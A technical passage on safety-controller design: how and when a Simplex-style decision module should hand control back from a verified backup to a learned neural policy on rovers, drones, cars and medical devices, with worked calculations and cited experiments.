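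Without such a proof, a timer still limits the number of takeovers, and the takeover test still keeps the system in its recoverable region. The designer loses only the guarantee that the machine will settle at its target. Many designers can accept that, since a machine still on its way to a destination doesn't need to settle yet. They can then choose the wait by weighing its drawbacks against those of another handover, as a later section does.

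The backup has to remain safe for the whole wait. This is easy for a parked rover but not for every machine. In Phan and colleagues' insulin study, a long timer could keep the pump off after the patient's blood glucose had begun to rise, and let it rise too high. A drone that hovers during the wait uses charge it needs for landing. The designer of such a system has to set the timer well below the time the backup can safely run, and provide another safe action, such as landing, in case the return condition still does not hold when the backup's safe running time is nearly over.

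## Testing whether the cause of the takeover has gone

The return conditions described so far test where the machine is, what the policy would do next and how long the backup has been in control. A machine can pass all these tests while the cause of the takeover remains. Suppose a drone's forward distance sensor fails and reports open space. The policy flies towards a wall until a second sensor triggers a takeover, and the backup retreats. A few seconds later the drone hovers in clear air, far enough from the wall to meet any distance threshold. A simulation of the policy that assumed a working sensor would also show no takeover. But the sensor is still broken, so the policy will fly towards the wall again if it regains control.

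### Six kinds of cause

The evidence that a cause has gone depends on the kind of cause:

| Cause | Example | Evidence that it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Passing situation | A box falls in front of a rover | The way is clear and the ordinary return condition holds |
| Intermittent sensor fault | A loose connector drops some readings | The sensor has agreed with an independent one for much longer than the usual gap between failures |
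| Permanent fault | A wheel bearing or motor fails | Someone has repaired the part and tested it under load |
| Unfamiliar input | A camera policy trained in clear weather meets fog | The inputs resemble the training data again, and the route avoids the fog |
| Repeatable policy error | The policy cuts the same corner every time | The policy or the route has changed, and the new one passes a test on that corner |
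| Software fault or attack | The policy's program hangs, or an intruder alters its output | The program has restarted from a trusted copy, its outputs arrive on time, and the intruder's way in is closed |

A takeover by itself rarely shows which of these causes is responsible. In an experiment in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the Scout Mini rover, which began a safety stop within one 100 ms sensor cycle. A single false reading of an object close to the rover would have produced the same stop. They recorded no such readings, but they recommend a separate fault detector for the sensors.

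*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) describes a monitor that separates some physical faults from software faults. The monitor uses a model to predict how the machine should move under the commands the actuators received, and compares the prediction with the actual motion. After filtering out fast fluctuations, it treats a large difference as a sign that the machine itself has changed. A bad command from the policy does not increase the difference, because the model receives the same command.

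In simulations of an aircraft's pitch, the monitor detected a physical change within 0.2 s in 99.9% of 5,000 runs. When a software fault made the main controller issue random commands, the monitor's reading stayed below its threshold, and the usual check on the aircraft's state triggered the takeover about 0.3 s after the fault began. A high reading at takeover therefore suggests damage to the machine, while a low one suggests a problem with the policy, its software or its surroundings. The evidence is incomplete, though. The filter removed a disturbance that oscillated 150 times a second, so the monitor missed it, and Wang and colleagues assume that sensors and actuators never fail.

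### Faults that the backup hides

Wang and colleagues use the monitor to trigger takeovers and, in one version of their backup, to correct the backup's commands. They give no rule for returning control. The monitor keeps working while the backup is in charge, so a designer could also require a low reading before a return. But the reading may be low only because the backup has stopped the machine from doing whatever revealed the fault. In one example, Wang and colleagues model a pendulum on a cart with a damaged wheel, which adds friction proportional to the cart's speed. If the backup holds the cart still, the extra friction disappears and the reading drops, although the wheel is as damaged as before.

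The PX4 autopilot flew the drone in Desai and colleagues' experiments. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the software can detect a failed motor by comparing the current it draws with the current expected for its command. Once a motor is flagged, it stays flagged until the motors are disarmed, because the reaction to the failure may be to stop that motor. A motor commanded to stop should draw no current, so a broken one would then pass the test.

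Unfamiliar inputs can disappear in the same way. If a drone flies into fog and the backup reverses out of it, the camera images look normal again, but the policy will return to the fog if it regains control and continues along its old route. The module can avoid this by recording where the takeover happened and requiring a route around that place. To check for a mechanical fault, the backup could repeat the relevant motion under safe conditions before the policy regains control, for example by driving the cart slowly and checking the friction.

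### How long a monitor must stay quiet

An intermittent fault may vanish briefly and return, so a common precaution is to require the monitor to report no fault for a set period. For example, PX4 can check whether two satellite-navigation receivers agree, by default to within 5 m horizontally. Before take-off, it clears a reported disagreement after the receivers have agreed for two seconds.

*Failsafe malfunction?*, a thread on the ArduPilot autopilot's user forum, discusses a flight log in which the radio receiver restored one channel for about a second, ending the lost-signal state. The channel for the pilot's mode switch was still dead, but the autopilot read it as the lowest switch position, which selected a manual mode. A second later the signal disappeared again, and the autopilot switched to flying the aircraft home. If the autopilot had required a few seconds of uninterrupted signal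 on every channel, it would have ignored the brief recovery.

The necessary length depends on how often the fault shows itself. Suppose a fault is still present and appears at random, every *g* seconds on average. The chance that it stays hidden for a quiet period of *q* seconds is

e^(−*q*/*g*).

If the fault appears every 10 s on average, it escapes a two-second test 82% of the time and a 30-second test 5% of the time. However, the module restarts the test after each failure, so a persistent fault eventually passes. The average time until it does is

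*g* · (e^(*q*/*g*) − 1),

which is about 190 s for the 30-second test. A longer quiet period makes mistaken returns rarer without ruling them out. It also delays correct ones. If the sensor is healthy but its monitor raises a false alarm every 10 s on average, the policy likewise waits about 190 s. The designer seldom knows *g* in advance, and a single takeover reveals little about it, so a quiet period works best together with a limit on the number of returns.

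*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* suggests monitoring the policy's inputs by estimating the network's uncertainty, comparing the inputs with the training data or looking for manipulation by an attacker. The researchers leave these monitors to future work, so their experiments do not show how long a monitor would need to go without raising an alarm before control returns to the policy.

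### What the policy proposes in shadow mode

While the backup controller is active, the policy can run in shadow mode, receiving live data and proposing actions that never reach the actuators. The decision module can apply the takeover test to each proposal and return control after, say, 100 acceptable proposals in a row. This takes little extra work because the module already has the test.

The evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because the policy is responding to states that the backup produces. Suppose the drone in the earlier wall example hovers 2 m from the wall and the policy proposes flying towards it at 1 m/s. Each proposal is safe for the next tenth of a second, so after ten seconds the policy has made 100 acceptable proposals. If the drone hovers perfectly still and the network is deterministic, these are all the same proposal. Control then returns to the policy, and the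 backup takes over again about a second later.

Shadow mode can also make a good policy look bad. A backup may leave a rover stopped facing a wall, a position the policy would never have reached by itself and that may never have occurred in its training. The policy's proposals there may be poor even if it drives well everywhere else.

Simulating several steps ahead solves part of the problem, because the simulation follows the states that the policy would visit. The system can also record the inputs from just before the takeover and run them through the policy again. An unchanged deterministic policy will propose the same unsafe action, so this test is useful only after someone has retrained the policy or restarted its software. If the policy then proposes a safe action for those inputs, at least that one mistake is fixed.

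Phan and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to return control once the policy's outputs have stabilised. This would help with the rover whose network alternated between holding its speed and accelerating, but it doesn't check whether the command is a good one. The drone's proposed command to fly into the wall is stable, and so is the output of a program that has crashed and keeps repeating its last command.

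### Restarting the software

If the policy's program has crashed or an intruder has altered it, waiting will not fix it. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, the learned policy and the safety software run in separate virtual machines on one computer. A hypervisor, the program that keeps the two apart, monitors the policy's virtual machine from outside, so malicious software inside that machine cannot interfere with the check. If the hypervisor detects abnormal behaviour, it can shut the machine down and restore a trusted copy.

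A restart clears a hung program or corrupted memory, but it does not remove a bug that the same input will trigger again, and it may not keep an attacker out. In the simulated attack on the Scout Mini rover, the researchers doubled the network's output by sending a number over an internet connection. A fresh copy with the same connection would accept the same number, so someone also has to close the connection.

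After a restart, the module should check that outputs arrive on time before it considers returning control. The margin can be very small. On the researchers' inverted pendulum, commands must arrive every 4 ms, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 ms, including the network's computation and communication in both directions. A program that runs slightly slower while it reloads its data would miss the deadline.

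### Retraining while the backup drives

A repeatable policy error remains until something about the policy or its task changes. In the Neural Simplex Architecture, Phan and colleagues use the time under the backup to change the policy. At each control step:

1. The network proposes an action in shadow mode.
2. A model simulates one step with that action, while the real machine follows the backup.
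3. The software stores the state, the action, the simulated result and a reward.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the network from the stored samples.

For the rover, an action that would trigger a takeover receives a penalty of 20,000 points, and one that reaches the target earns 10,000. Every other action receives a small penalty that grows with the distance to the target. The researchers also add random noise to the recorded proposals so that the network learns about actions it would not normally choose. These noisy actions never reach the motors. They found that adding this noise and storing samples while the policy was in charge both made retraining more effective.

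They avoid using the backup's actions as examples because the network would learn to imitate the backup and perform worse. A separate experiment with a simulated pendulum shows another danger. It used networks trained for a million steps with each of two learning algorithms. In one version, the backup's action replaced every unrecoverable proposal, and the network learned only from the replacement. These networks proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. In the other version, the software stored the network's own bad proposal with a penalty and then ended the run safely. Those networks completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without proposing an unrecoverable action. If a backup corrects a policy during training and the learning algorithm receives only the correction, the policy may therefore not learn to avoid its mistakes.

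During the rover's 10,000 runs, the backup took over in 456, which allowed about 71,000 updates. The researchers then tested the network without a backup from the same 1,000 starting positions at several stages:

| Result in 1,000 test runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered the takeover condition | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
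| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

The final network was both safer and better at its task, but it improved unevenly. After 20,000 updates, the network triggered the takeover condition less often but ran out of time more often, and its average reward was slightly lower than before retraining.

Phan and colleagues also continued the original training, and found that even three million more samples helped much less than the 71,000 updates of online retraining. They attribute the advantage of online retraining to its focus on states that the system actually visits. But retraining used far more than 71,000 samples, because the software stored one at every step, whichever controller was in charge. At roughly 140 steps a run, 10,000 runs produce about 1.4 million new samples. Retraining therefore did better with about half as much data as the extra training, rather than the 1/42 found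 by comparing updates with samples. The 12 obstacles also stayed in the same places during training, retraining and testing, so the results mainly show that the network corrected mistakes in a familiar field.

Retraining made takeovers much rarer over hundreds of runs, but the figures are weaker evidence about any single return. Phan and colleagues write that the module can return control with high confidence that the network will not repeat its mistakes, but the network received on average only about 156 updates in each run with a takeover. The first 20,000 updates, equivalent to about 128 such runs, removed only 21 of the 100 failures. The store of samples also began with a million from the original training. If each update draws 64 samples at random, a typical number, 156 updates use about 1% of the store. The network may therefore regain control without having learned from the action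 that caused the takeover, so each return still needs its own check.

The artificial pancreas, the undertrained insulin controller described earlier, improved much faster. The researchers had stopped its original training after 107,000 steps to imitate a controller that does not suit its patient. Without a backup, this network proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining it did so in none, and its average reward was 2.9 times as high. The paper reports only 61 updates, but the backup took over in 250 runs, and the method as described updates the network at every step under the backup, which should have produced at least 250 updates. Whatever the correct number, the pancreas is a favourable test of retraining, because a badly undertrained network has large errors that are easy to correct.

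More recently, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2026) listed training a network directly on a physical system as one of the benefits of its design. But the researchers trained both of their networks in simulation, so their results do not test this benefit.

### Trusting a policy that has changed

Engineers tested the original network, but if it is retrained after a takeover, control returns to a version they have not checked. An update that corrects one mistake can introduce another elsewhere.

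The usual reply is that the safety argument doesn't depend on those tests, because the decision module checks the new network's actions just as it checked the old one's. Performance can still fall during retraining, as the rover's extra timeouts showed. A retrained policy may also start to perform worse on something the safety rules don't cover, such as battery life, without triggering a takeover.

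A more cautious design would retrain a copy of the network while the original stays in use. The copy would replace the original only after passing a fixed set of tests, including recorded inputs from earlier takeovers. The original may repeat its mistake in the meantime, but engineers can go back to a known version. After the replacement, the trusted copy used for software restarts has to include the update, because restoring an older version would also restore the mistake.

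### Who may return control

Once the evidence is good enough, either the software or a person decides whether to return control. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes both arrangements. The pendulum's learned policy regains control automatically when an instability index, which is 1 at the edge of the proven region, falls below 0.1. The rover's safety stop is latched, so a human operator has to acknowledge it before control returns. The original Simplex also left a rejected controller disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand.

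Most of the detailed public rules come from conventional autopilots, which switch between flight modes that engineers have designed and tested, such as following a mission or flying home. The rules were therefore not written for an unproven neural network, but they are still useful examples of how to divide the decision between software and people.

PX4 combines automatic resumption of the mission with a latch. After most failures, the aircraft holds its position for a set delay. If a satellite-navigation fault clears during the delay, the aircraft resumes its mission. Once it has started to fly home or land, it continues even if the fault clears. Likewise, if it starts to fly home because the battery's estimated remaining flight time is short, it continues even if the estimate later improves. Presumably the designers wanted to prevent a larger-scale form of chattering, in which an intermittent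 fault makes the aircraft repeatedly turn for home and then back towards its mission.

ArduPilot, another widely used open-source autopilot, relies more on the pilot. According to ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, a multicopter that starts to fly home after losing the pilot's radio signal keeps flying home when the signal comes back. To resume the previous mode, the pilot has to move the mode switch to another position and back. ArduPilot's *Failsafe* gives the same rule for mode changes caused by a low battery, a lost ground station or missing terrain data.

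| Event | What happens when the fault clears | What restores normal flight |
|---|---|---|
| PX4: navigation fault during the initial delay | The mission resumes | The software |
| PX4: navigation fault after the flight home has begun | The flight home continues | A new mode command |
| PX4: failed motor | The fault flag stays | Disarming the motors |
| ArduPilot: lost radio signal on a multicopter | The aircraft stays in its emergency mode | The pilot, with the mode switch |

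One reason for a latch is that people may not be ready when control comes back. In *Expected mode after failsafe recovery?*, a hobbyist says he liked having to move the switch because control never came back unexpectedly. If he had missed the warning, having to move the switch also let him know that the signal had been lost. He relied on this rule when he flew a plane out over the ocean, and he blames an inconsistency in the mode after recovery for the crash that destroyed it.

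The inconsistency may come from how the software detects the pilot's decision. According to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, a fixed-wing aircraft also stays in its emergency mode when the signal returns. But if the pilot moved the mode switch during the outage, the new mode takes effect as soon as the signal returns, even though the pilot chose it without current information about the aircraft. In the forum log described earlier, nobody made a choice, because the autopilot read a dead channel as a switch position. A system that requires human approval should therefore accept it only over a working connection, and only if the person gave it after seeing the machine's current state.

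### Limiting the number of retries

A retry limit combines automatic return with a latch. The software returns control automatically at first, but after a few takeovers in quick succession, it leaves the backup in charge until a person intervenes or the mission changes.

A few retries can be enough to recognise a persistent cause. Suppose 80% of takeovers have a passing cause and 20% have a persistent one. Suppose also that the chance of a quick repeat, meaning another takeover within a minute of the return, is 10% for a passing cause and 90% for a persistent one. After one quick repeat, the probability that the cause is persistent rises from 20% to 69%. After two in a row, it is 95%. A module that latches at the second repeat would catch 81% of persistent causes and wrongly latch after 1% of passing ones. These percentages are invented, and a designer would have to estimate the real ones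 from logs, but the conclusion holds whenever persistent causes lead to repeats much more often than passing ones do.

A retry limit would stop the drone in front of the wall from flying back and forth until its battery ran down, which a wider hysteresis band or a longer timer could not do. With a band of half a metre, takeovers came every 1.2 s, so a limit of two quick repeats would end the cycle at the third takeover, 2.4 s after the first. The drone would still need a new route, but the module could report that it was stuck.

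The module also has to stop counting old takeovers, or it would eventually permanently disable the policy on a drone that has one takeover an hour for unrelated reasons. Counting only repeats within a minute solves this, but misses a policy that makes the same mistake on every ten-minute lap. The module can catch that mistake by keeping a separate count for each place or type of situation.

Some aircraft take off vertically, like a multicopter, and then fly forward on a wing. If such an aircraft can no longer fly on its wing, perhaps because a motor or control surface has failed, the PX4 autopilot switches it back to multicopter flight. PX4's automatic mission and take-off modes then do not retry the change to forward flight, because another attempt would probably fail too. They can try again after a pilot or ground station commands the change, or after the autopilot restarts.

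This rule limits the aircraft to multicopter flight, in which it has much less range. A false alarm can impose the same restriction on a healthy aircraft. According to the PX4 documentation, the check for a failed forward motor may also report a working motor that cannot keep up in a strong headwind. The software then blocks forward flight until a restart, even after the wind drops. A strict latch therefore suits faults that the monitor identifies reliably, or those where another failed attempt would be dangerous.

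A latch also needs a plan for when nobody answers a request for approval. If a drone is beyond radio range, its backup controller must be able to land or fly home without approval. The decision to return control to the learned policy can then wait until the drone is on the ground.

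## Preparing the learned policy for the moment of handover

Even when the machine is well inside the recoverable region and the cause of the takeover has gone, the policy's first commands may differ sharply from the backup's last ones. If the backup has been driving a rover slowly and the policy commands full throttle, the rover lurches forward, its stopping distance grows, and the backup may have to take over again within a second or two. Often the policy itself is sound, but it or the software between it and the motors is still using memory from before the takeover. A simulation of the policy would predict the lurch only if it included that memory.

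### What can be out of date

Most controllers on real machines have memory that can become outdated, either in the network or in the conventional software around it. A network that computes its action from the current measurements alone has no such memory.

| Memory | What it holds | Problem after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | The accumulated difference between target and measurement | It may have kept adding up an error that the policy had no power to correct |
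| Filter | A smoothed version of recent commands | It starts from the policy's last command, not the backup's |
| Previous-action inputs | The policy's last one or two actions | The machine has since followed other commands |
| Observation history | The last *N* measurements and actions | Old entries sit next to new ones as if no time had passed |
| Recurrent memory | Numbers that a recurrent network passes from one step to the next | They summarise the situation before the takeover |

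*Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) describes a walking robot with several of these. Its networks take their own two previous actions as input, along with the robot's motion. They output target joint angles 50 times a second, and other software interpolates from the previous action to the new one and smooths the result. The robot has no backup controller, but if one had moved the legs since the networks' last action, the interpolation would start from a pose the robot had already left.

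The network in *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) takes a history of the last *N* steps as input. Because it has no long-term memory, it also receives a flag for whether the robot has already jumped. A backup controller that interrupted the jump would have to make sure this flag was correct when it returned control.

### Bumpless transfer

Control engineers have long dealt with this problem in conventional controllers. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) describes bumpless transfer as avoiding a jump in the command when a controller is switched on, replaces another or gets new settings. The usual method is to set the idle controller's internal state so that its first output matches the current command.

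The method matters for learned policies because a network often controls the machine through conventional controllers. In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) simulate a self-driving car whose network predicts a steering angle and a target speed. PID controllers then compute the throttle, brake and steering commands from the error's current value, its sum over time and its rate of change.

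A simpler PI controller, without the rate-of-change term, is enough to show the effect. Suppose it sets a rover's throttle, in per cent, to

40*e* + *I*,

where *e* is the target speed minus the actual speed in m/s, and the integral term *I* grows by 20*e* every second. The rover needs 50% throttle for each m/s of steady speed. When the policy drives steadily at its target of 0.8 m/s, *e* is zero and *I* is 40.

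The backup now takes over and drives at 0.4 m/s, with 20% throttle, for ten seconds. The policy's target stays at 0.8 m/s, so *e* is 0.4 throughout. The effect of the return depends on what the software did with *I*. The table assumes that the rover's speed follows the throttle with a time constant of one second:

| Integral term | *I* at the return | First throttle command | Highest speed afterwards | Time to reach 0.7 m/s |
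|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept running | 120 | 136%, capped at 100% | 1.53 m/s | 0.2 s |
| Frozen at the takeover | 40 | 56% | 0.83 m/s | 0.7 s |
| Reset to zero | 0 | 16% | 0.80 m/s | 6.5 s |
| Set to match the backup | 4 | 20% | 0.80 m/s | 6.0 s |

In the first row, the rover reaches almost twice the speed the policy commanded. If it brakes at 1.6 m/s², it needs 0.73 m to stop instead of 0.20 m, so an obstacle that would have been harmless at the commanded speed can trigger a takeover. The integral term starts growing again as soon as the backup slows the rover, which leads to another lurch.

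The last row shows bumpless transfer. The software sets *I* to the backup's last throttle minus 40*e*, or 20 − 16 = 4, so the throttle starts at 20%. The rover then takes six seconds to reach 0.7 m/s, because *I* has to build up to 40 again. Freezing *I* works better here, despite the 36-point jump, because the ground has not changed and 40 is still the right value. If the rover had meanwhile picked up a load or reached a slope, the frozen value would be wrong.

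The internal state of a more complex controller contains more than one number, and engineers have several ways to set it. *A Minimum-Footprint Implementation of Discrete-Time ADRC* (2021) describes two. If there is time, the idle controller can keep running while the software replaces the idle controller's output with the active controller's, so that the idle controller's state settles to match the command being applied. Otherwise, the software can calculate the state directly from the current measurement and that command. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) instead chooses the state that brings the new controller's hypothetical past inputs and outputs as close as possible to the real ones.

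*Adaptive Control* (2024) prepares a digital controller that stores past samples by filling its memory, one step at a time, with the commands actually applied. During this time, the software sets the target equal to the current measurement, so the error is zero. The controller takes over once the memory is full. Its first command equals the last one applied, provided that the controller has an integrator and the measurement stayed constant while the memory filled. The instructions in *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* also start from a machine in a steady state. It is therefore easier to return control smoothly during a hover or at constant speed than in the middle of an evasive manoeuvre.

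### What carries over to a neural policy

The conventional parts around the network can use these methods unchanged. The software can set the integrators, start each filter from the backup's last command, and fill the observation history with sensor measurements taken while the backup was in control.

A linear controller's output depends on its internal state in a simple way, so the software can solve for the state that gives the desired output. A neural network without internal memory has no such state to set, because its inputs alone determine its output. With a recurrent network, a search might find a memory state that makes the first action match the backup's, but many different states could do so. The one it finds may not resemble any that arose in training, and the second action may not be sensible.

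Matching the policy's first action to the backup's last one may not be desirable. If the backup has been braking as hard as it can, returning control to a policy that starts by braking just as hard has no benefit.

Training can also help smooth the handover. The walking robot's networks lose reward whenever an action differs from the previous one, and lose more if the rate of change itself changes abruptly. Since they also take their last two actions as input, they can learn to start close to those actions. If the software puts the backup's commands in those inputs at handover, the network should begin smoothly, as long as the commands resemble actions it encountered in training. The commands from an emergency stop may not resemble them.

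### Warming up in shadow mode

In Luo and colleagues' design, only one controller normally runs, which saves computation and energy. The idle one therefore has no information about the car's current state. When the decision module triggers a switch, it first runs the idle controller in shadow mode to bring it up to date, then connects it to the car. Luo and colleagues do not say how long this warm-up lasts.

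The procedure applies to whichever controller the module has selected, including the backup. Applying it to the backup would be dangerous in a system that relies on a proven takeover test, because the backup must be able to act at every check, so only the learned policy can safely be left unprepared.

How long the policy needs to warm up depends on its memory. A history of 20 steps at 50 steps a second takes 0.4 s to refill. A recurrent network has no fixed limit like this, but engineers can measure how long it needs by starting two copies with different memories, feeding both the same recorded inputs and counting the steps until their actions agree. If the actions never agree, a warm-up alone will not remove the stale memory, and the software should also reset it.

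Shadow mode refreshes the policy's observations, but it also leaves an integrator running, which gave the worst result in the rover table. The previous-action inputs can cause a similar problem. Suppose a backup holds a drone still for ten seconds while the policy proposes flying forward at 1 m/s. If the software records the policy's proposals as its previous actions, the history shows ten seconds of forward commands with no movement. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* uses a history so that the network can infer how the robot responds. A drone policy trained in the same way might react as if there were a strong headwind and request much more power when it regains control. The software should therefore record the commands that the actuators received, whichever controller sent them.

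### Choosing where to hand over

Some moments are bad for a handover, however well the software has prepared the policy. *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* (2023) reports that a legged robot can fall over if a policy takes control while the robot is in an unsuitable posture. The researchers train the policies for different terrains to share some states, and train another network to estimate from the robot's current state whether a switch would succeed.

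Luo and colleagues use fixed rules based on the road. Their module may return control on main roads, overpasses and freeways, but not at intersections, during lane changes or on roundabouts. The two controllers drive at different speeds, and an abrupt change between them can make the car unstable, so the rules can also adjust the car's speed before a switch.

They tested the rules by removing them, with 30 runs on each of four tracks. Removing them made little difference on three tracks. On the fourth, a long freeway with light traffic, the car failed to complete four runs instead of none when a planner made the decision to return control, and two instead of one under a simpler decision rule. With the planner, the car returned control about three times per run with or without the rules, so the rules seem to have improved the returns rather than reduced their number. The median freeway run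 also took longer with the rules, at 362 s compared with 337 s without them.

The difference between four failures and none in 30 runs could still be due to chance. The result also provides little evidence about the ban on intersections and roundabouts, which should matter most in city traffic. Luo and colleagues suspect that the freeway failures came from switching at high speed without slowing down first. The experiment removed all the rules together, so the effect of the ban cannot be separated from the effect of slowing down first.

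Restricting the states in which handover is allowed can also delay it. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports on a real pendulum on a cart, with one learned policy to swing it up and another to balance it. The researchers first allowed the switch only in a region that their stability analysis supported, but found this too restrictive. Even with their final rule, the swing-up typically took 15 to 40 s, and in one test the pendulum swung for 200 s without entering the switching region.

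### Limiting the first commands

A rate limit caps how much the command can change in each control step. The limiter stores the previous command, so the software must initialize it with the backup's last command. In the rover example with the frozen integral term, a limit of 40 percentage points a second would spread the 36-point jump over 0.9 seconds. The rover would still reach its target speed far sooner than with the matched term.

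For the drone at the wall, a limit of 2 m/s per second on returns would make each reversal take 1 s instead of 0.1 s and need a tenth of the acceleration, but the drone would still fly back to the wall.

The limit must not apply when the backup takes over, since the backup may need full braking at once. The limit can also delay the policy's own braking just after a return, so the takeover test has to check the limiter's output rather than the policy's original command.

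### Blending the two controllers

Instead of limiting the change, the module can mix the two commands:

command = *W* · policy + (1 − *W*) · backup.

An ordinary Simplex system uses only *W* = 0 and *W* = 1. For a gradual return, *W* would rise from 0 to 1 over a second or two.

The car that Ramakrishna and colleagues built, described earlier, blends all the time. It learned its weights by trial and error, with a reward for speed, a smaller reward when the camera saw only one edge of the lane and a large penalty when it saw neither. The weight can change by at most 0.05 per control cycle. A full return at that rate would take 20 cycles, or about 2.6 s, during which the car would travel 1.7 m at its top speed of 0.65 m/s.

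With the two controllers mixed, the car left the track about 60% less often than with the network alone. This is weak evidence for mixing a policy with a proven backup, because the car's backup was also unreliable. That backup, a lane follower, can choose only three steering angles, and at 0.65 m/s it left the track in curves ten times in ten laps, compared with eight times for the network. The experiment does show that two fallible controllers can correct some of each other's errors.

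The longer control cycle also lowers the car's maximum speed. Ramakrishna and colleagues limit the speed to 0.09 m divided by the length of a control cycle, where 0.09 m is the shortest distance from the track's edge at which the car can still turn in time. Increasing the cycle from 80 to 130 ms lowers the limit from about 1.1 to 0.7 m/s. A blend used only during returns would lower it for a few seconds at a time.

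Safety is the harder problem, because a mixture of two commands can be dangerous even if the backup's command is safe. Suppose a post stands directly ahead of a rover, and the backup would pass it on the right while the policy would pass it on the left. Each command is safe by itself, but a gradual return has to pass through an equal mixture of the two, which steers the rover straight into the post.

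When the commands differ only in how hard they brake or accelerate, mixing them is less risky. The earlier rover, 1.35 m from an obstacle at 2 m/s, could not safely accelerate at 1 m/s². If the module mixes that command with the backup's full braking at 2 m/s², the mixture passes the takeover test as long as the policy's weight is below about 0.82.

The decision module therefore has to apply the takeover test to the exact mixed command that will go to the actuators. If the mixture fails, the module sends the backup's command in full and starts the return again later. With this check, the safety proof covers the mixture like any other proposed command. A rate limit carries the same risk as blending, since it also moves the steering through straight ahead when the command changes from right to left.

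## Weighing a quick return against repeated handovers

A smooth handover makes each return less disruptive, but the designer still has to decide how soon to try one. Returning control while the threat is still there leads to another takeover, and waiting too long wastes time under the backup. Once the designer expresses both losses in the same unit, they can calculate the best waiting time.

### A model of the wait between tries

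The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose glare blinds the camera that the learned policy steers by, and the decision module cannot detect it. The duration of the glare is exponentially distributed with a mean of τ = 10 s, so glare that has already lasted 20 s is just as likely to end in the next second as glare that has just begun. The module tries to return control to the policy every *d* seconds. If the glare is still there, the backup takes over again at once. The failed try takes no time, but its jerky motion and wear are as bad as *c* = 2 s of delay.

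Let *q* = e^(−*d*/τ), the chance that glare present at one try is still present at the next. The chance of at least *k* failed tries is *q*^*k*, so the average number of failures is *q* + *q*² + … = *q*/(1 − *q*). The successful try comes one interval after the last failure, at *d*/(1 − *q*) on average. The glare ends at τ on average, and the difference is time wasted under the backup. The expected cost is therefore

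*c* · *q*/(1 − *q*) + *d*/(1 − *q*) − τ.

| Wait between tries, *d* | Average failed tries | Cost of failed tries | Time wasted after the glare ends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4.5 | 9.0 s | 1.0 s | 10.1 s |
| 6 s | 1.2 | 2.4 s | 3.3 s | 5.7 s |
| 10 s | 0.6 | 1.2 s | 5.8 s | 7.0 s |
| 20 s | 0.2 | 0.3 s | 13.1 s | 13.4 s |

A simple formula gives roughly the best wait. If *d* is much shorter than τ, there are about τ/*d* − ½ failed tries, and the glare ends on average halfway between two tries, which wastes *d*/2. The cost is then about *c*τ/*d* + *d*/2 − *c*/2. Its derivative, −*c*τ/*d*² + ½, is zero at

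*d* = √(2*c*τ) = √40 ≈ 6.3 s.

The optimal wait is 5.7 s, but any wait between 4 and 8 s gives a penalty at most 10% above the minimum. A similarly flat minimum may explain why Phan and colleagues found that the exact margin in their return rules mattered little.

The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the assumed τ. If a designer assumed that glare lasts 10 s on average and chose a 6 s wait, but the true average was 40 s, the penalty would be 15.4 s per threat, compared with 12.0 s for the best wait.

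When the designer doesn't know τ, failed tries give evidence about it. Suppose half of all threats last 10 s on average and the other half 40 s. After three failed tries 6 s apart, the probability that the current threat is of the longer kind has risen from 50% to 79%, so the module should wait longer before the fourth. If a threat never clears, like the wall in front of the drone, every try fails, and only a retry limit or a new route helps.

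### When a monitor can see the threat

A perfect glare detector would let the module return control the moment the glare ended, with no time lost. If the detector needed three seconds without glare to confirm that it had ended, the time lost would be 3 s, still less than the 5.7 s lost with the best blind schedule.

A real detector makes mistakes. If it has probability *p* of missing glare that is still there at each check, only those misses lead to failed tries, so *c* in the formula becomes *pc*. With *p* = 0.1, the best wait between checks falls to about 2 s and the expected cost to 1.9 s. False alarms matter less here. If the detector also reported glare at 20% of the checks after the glare had gone, the average delay would grow by 0.5 s.

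This calculation assumes that each miss is independent of the last one. But a backup can hide a fault from the monitor, for example by keeping a cart with a damaged wheel stationary. The monitor then misses the fault at every check. The module tries a return every 2 s and loses 10.1 s, about 75% more than it would lose if it had no monitor and waited 6 s.

### When a takeover can fail

So far the backup has always taken over successfully, so a failed try has lost only time. If instead one takeover in 1,000 fails, and the designer counts a crash as an hour of lost time, each failed try loses another 3.6 s on average, or 5.6 s in total, and the best wait rises from 5.7 to 9.0 s. If a quarter of takeovers failed, about the rate in the drone simulations by Desai and colleagues, the best wait would be 46 s, and the designer would gain more from making takeovers reliable than from tuning the return.

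Designers who refuse to equate a crash with some number of seconds can still estimate how often a takeover will fail. If one takeover in 1,000 fails, a 2 s wait leads to a failed takeover in about one threat out of 220, and a 6 s wait in about one out of 820. The module cannot tell in advance which attempt to return control will need a takeover, so every attempt carries some of this risk.

### Penalising switches

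Designers who use training or planning to decide when to switch usually penalize handovers in the reward. Tsai and colleagues, whose network chooses among sets of quadcopter gains, subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever the network picks a different set from the last one. The network also receives its previous choice as an input, since the penalty depends on that choice.

Even with the penalty, many switches gained very little, as the tests with longer holds showed. The penalty is one of several reward terms, so the network still switches whenever the predicted gain in the other terms is slightly larger than the penalty. A timer blocks early switches regardless of the predicted gain, including the few that would have been worth making.

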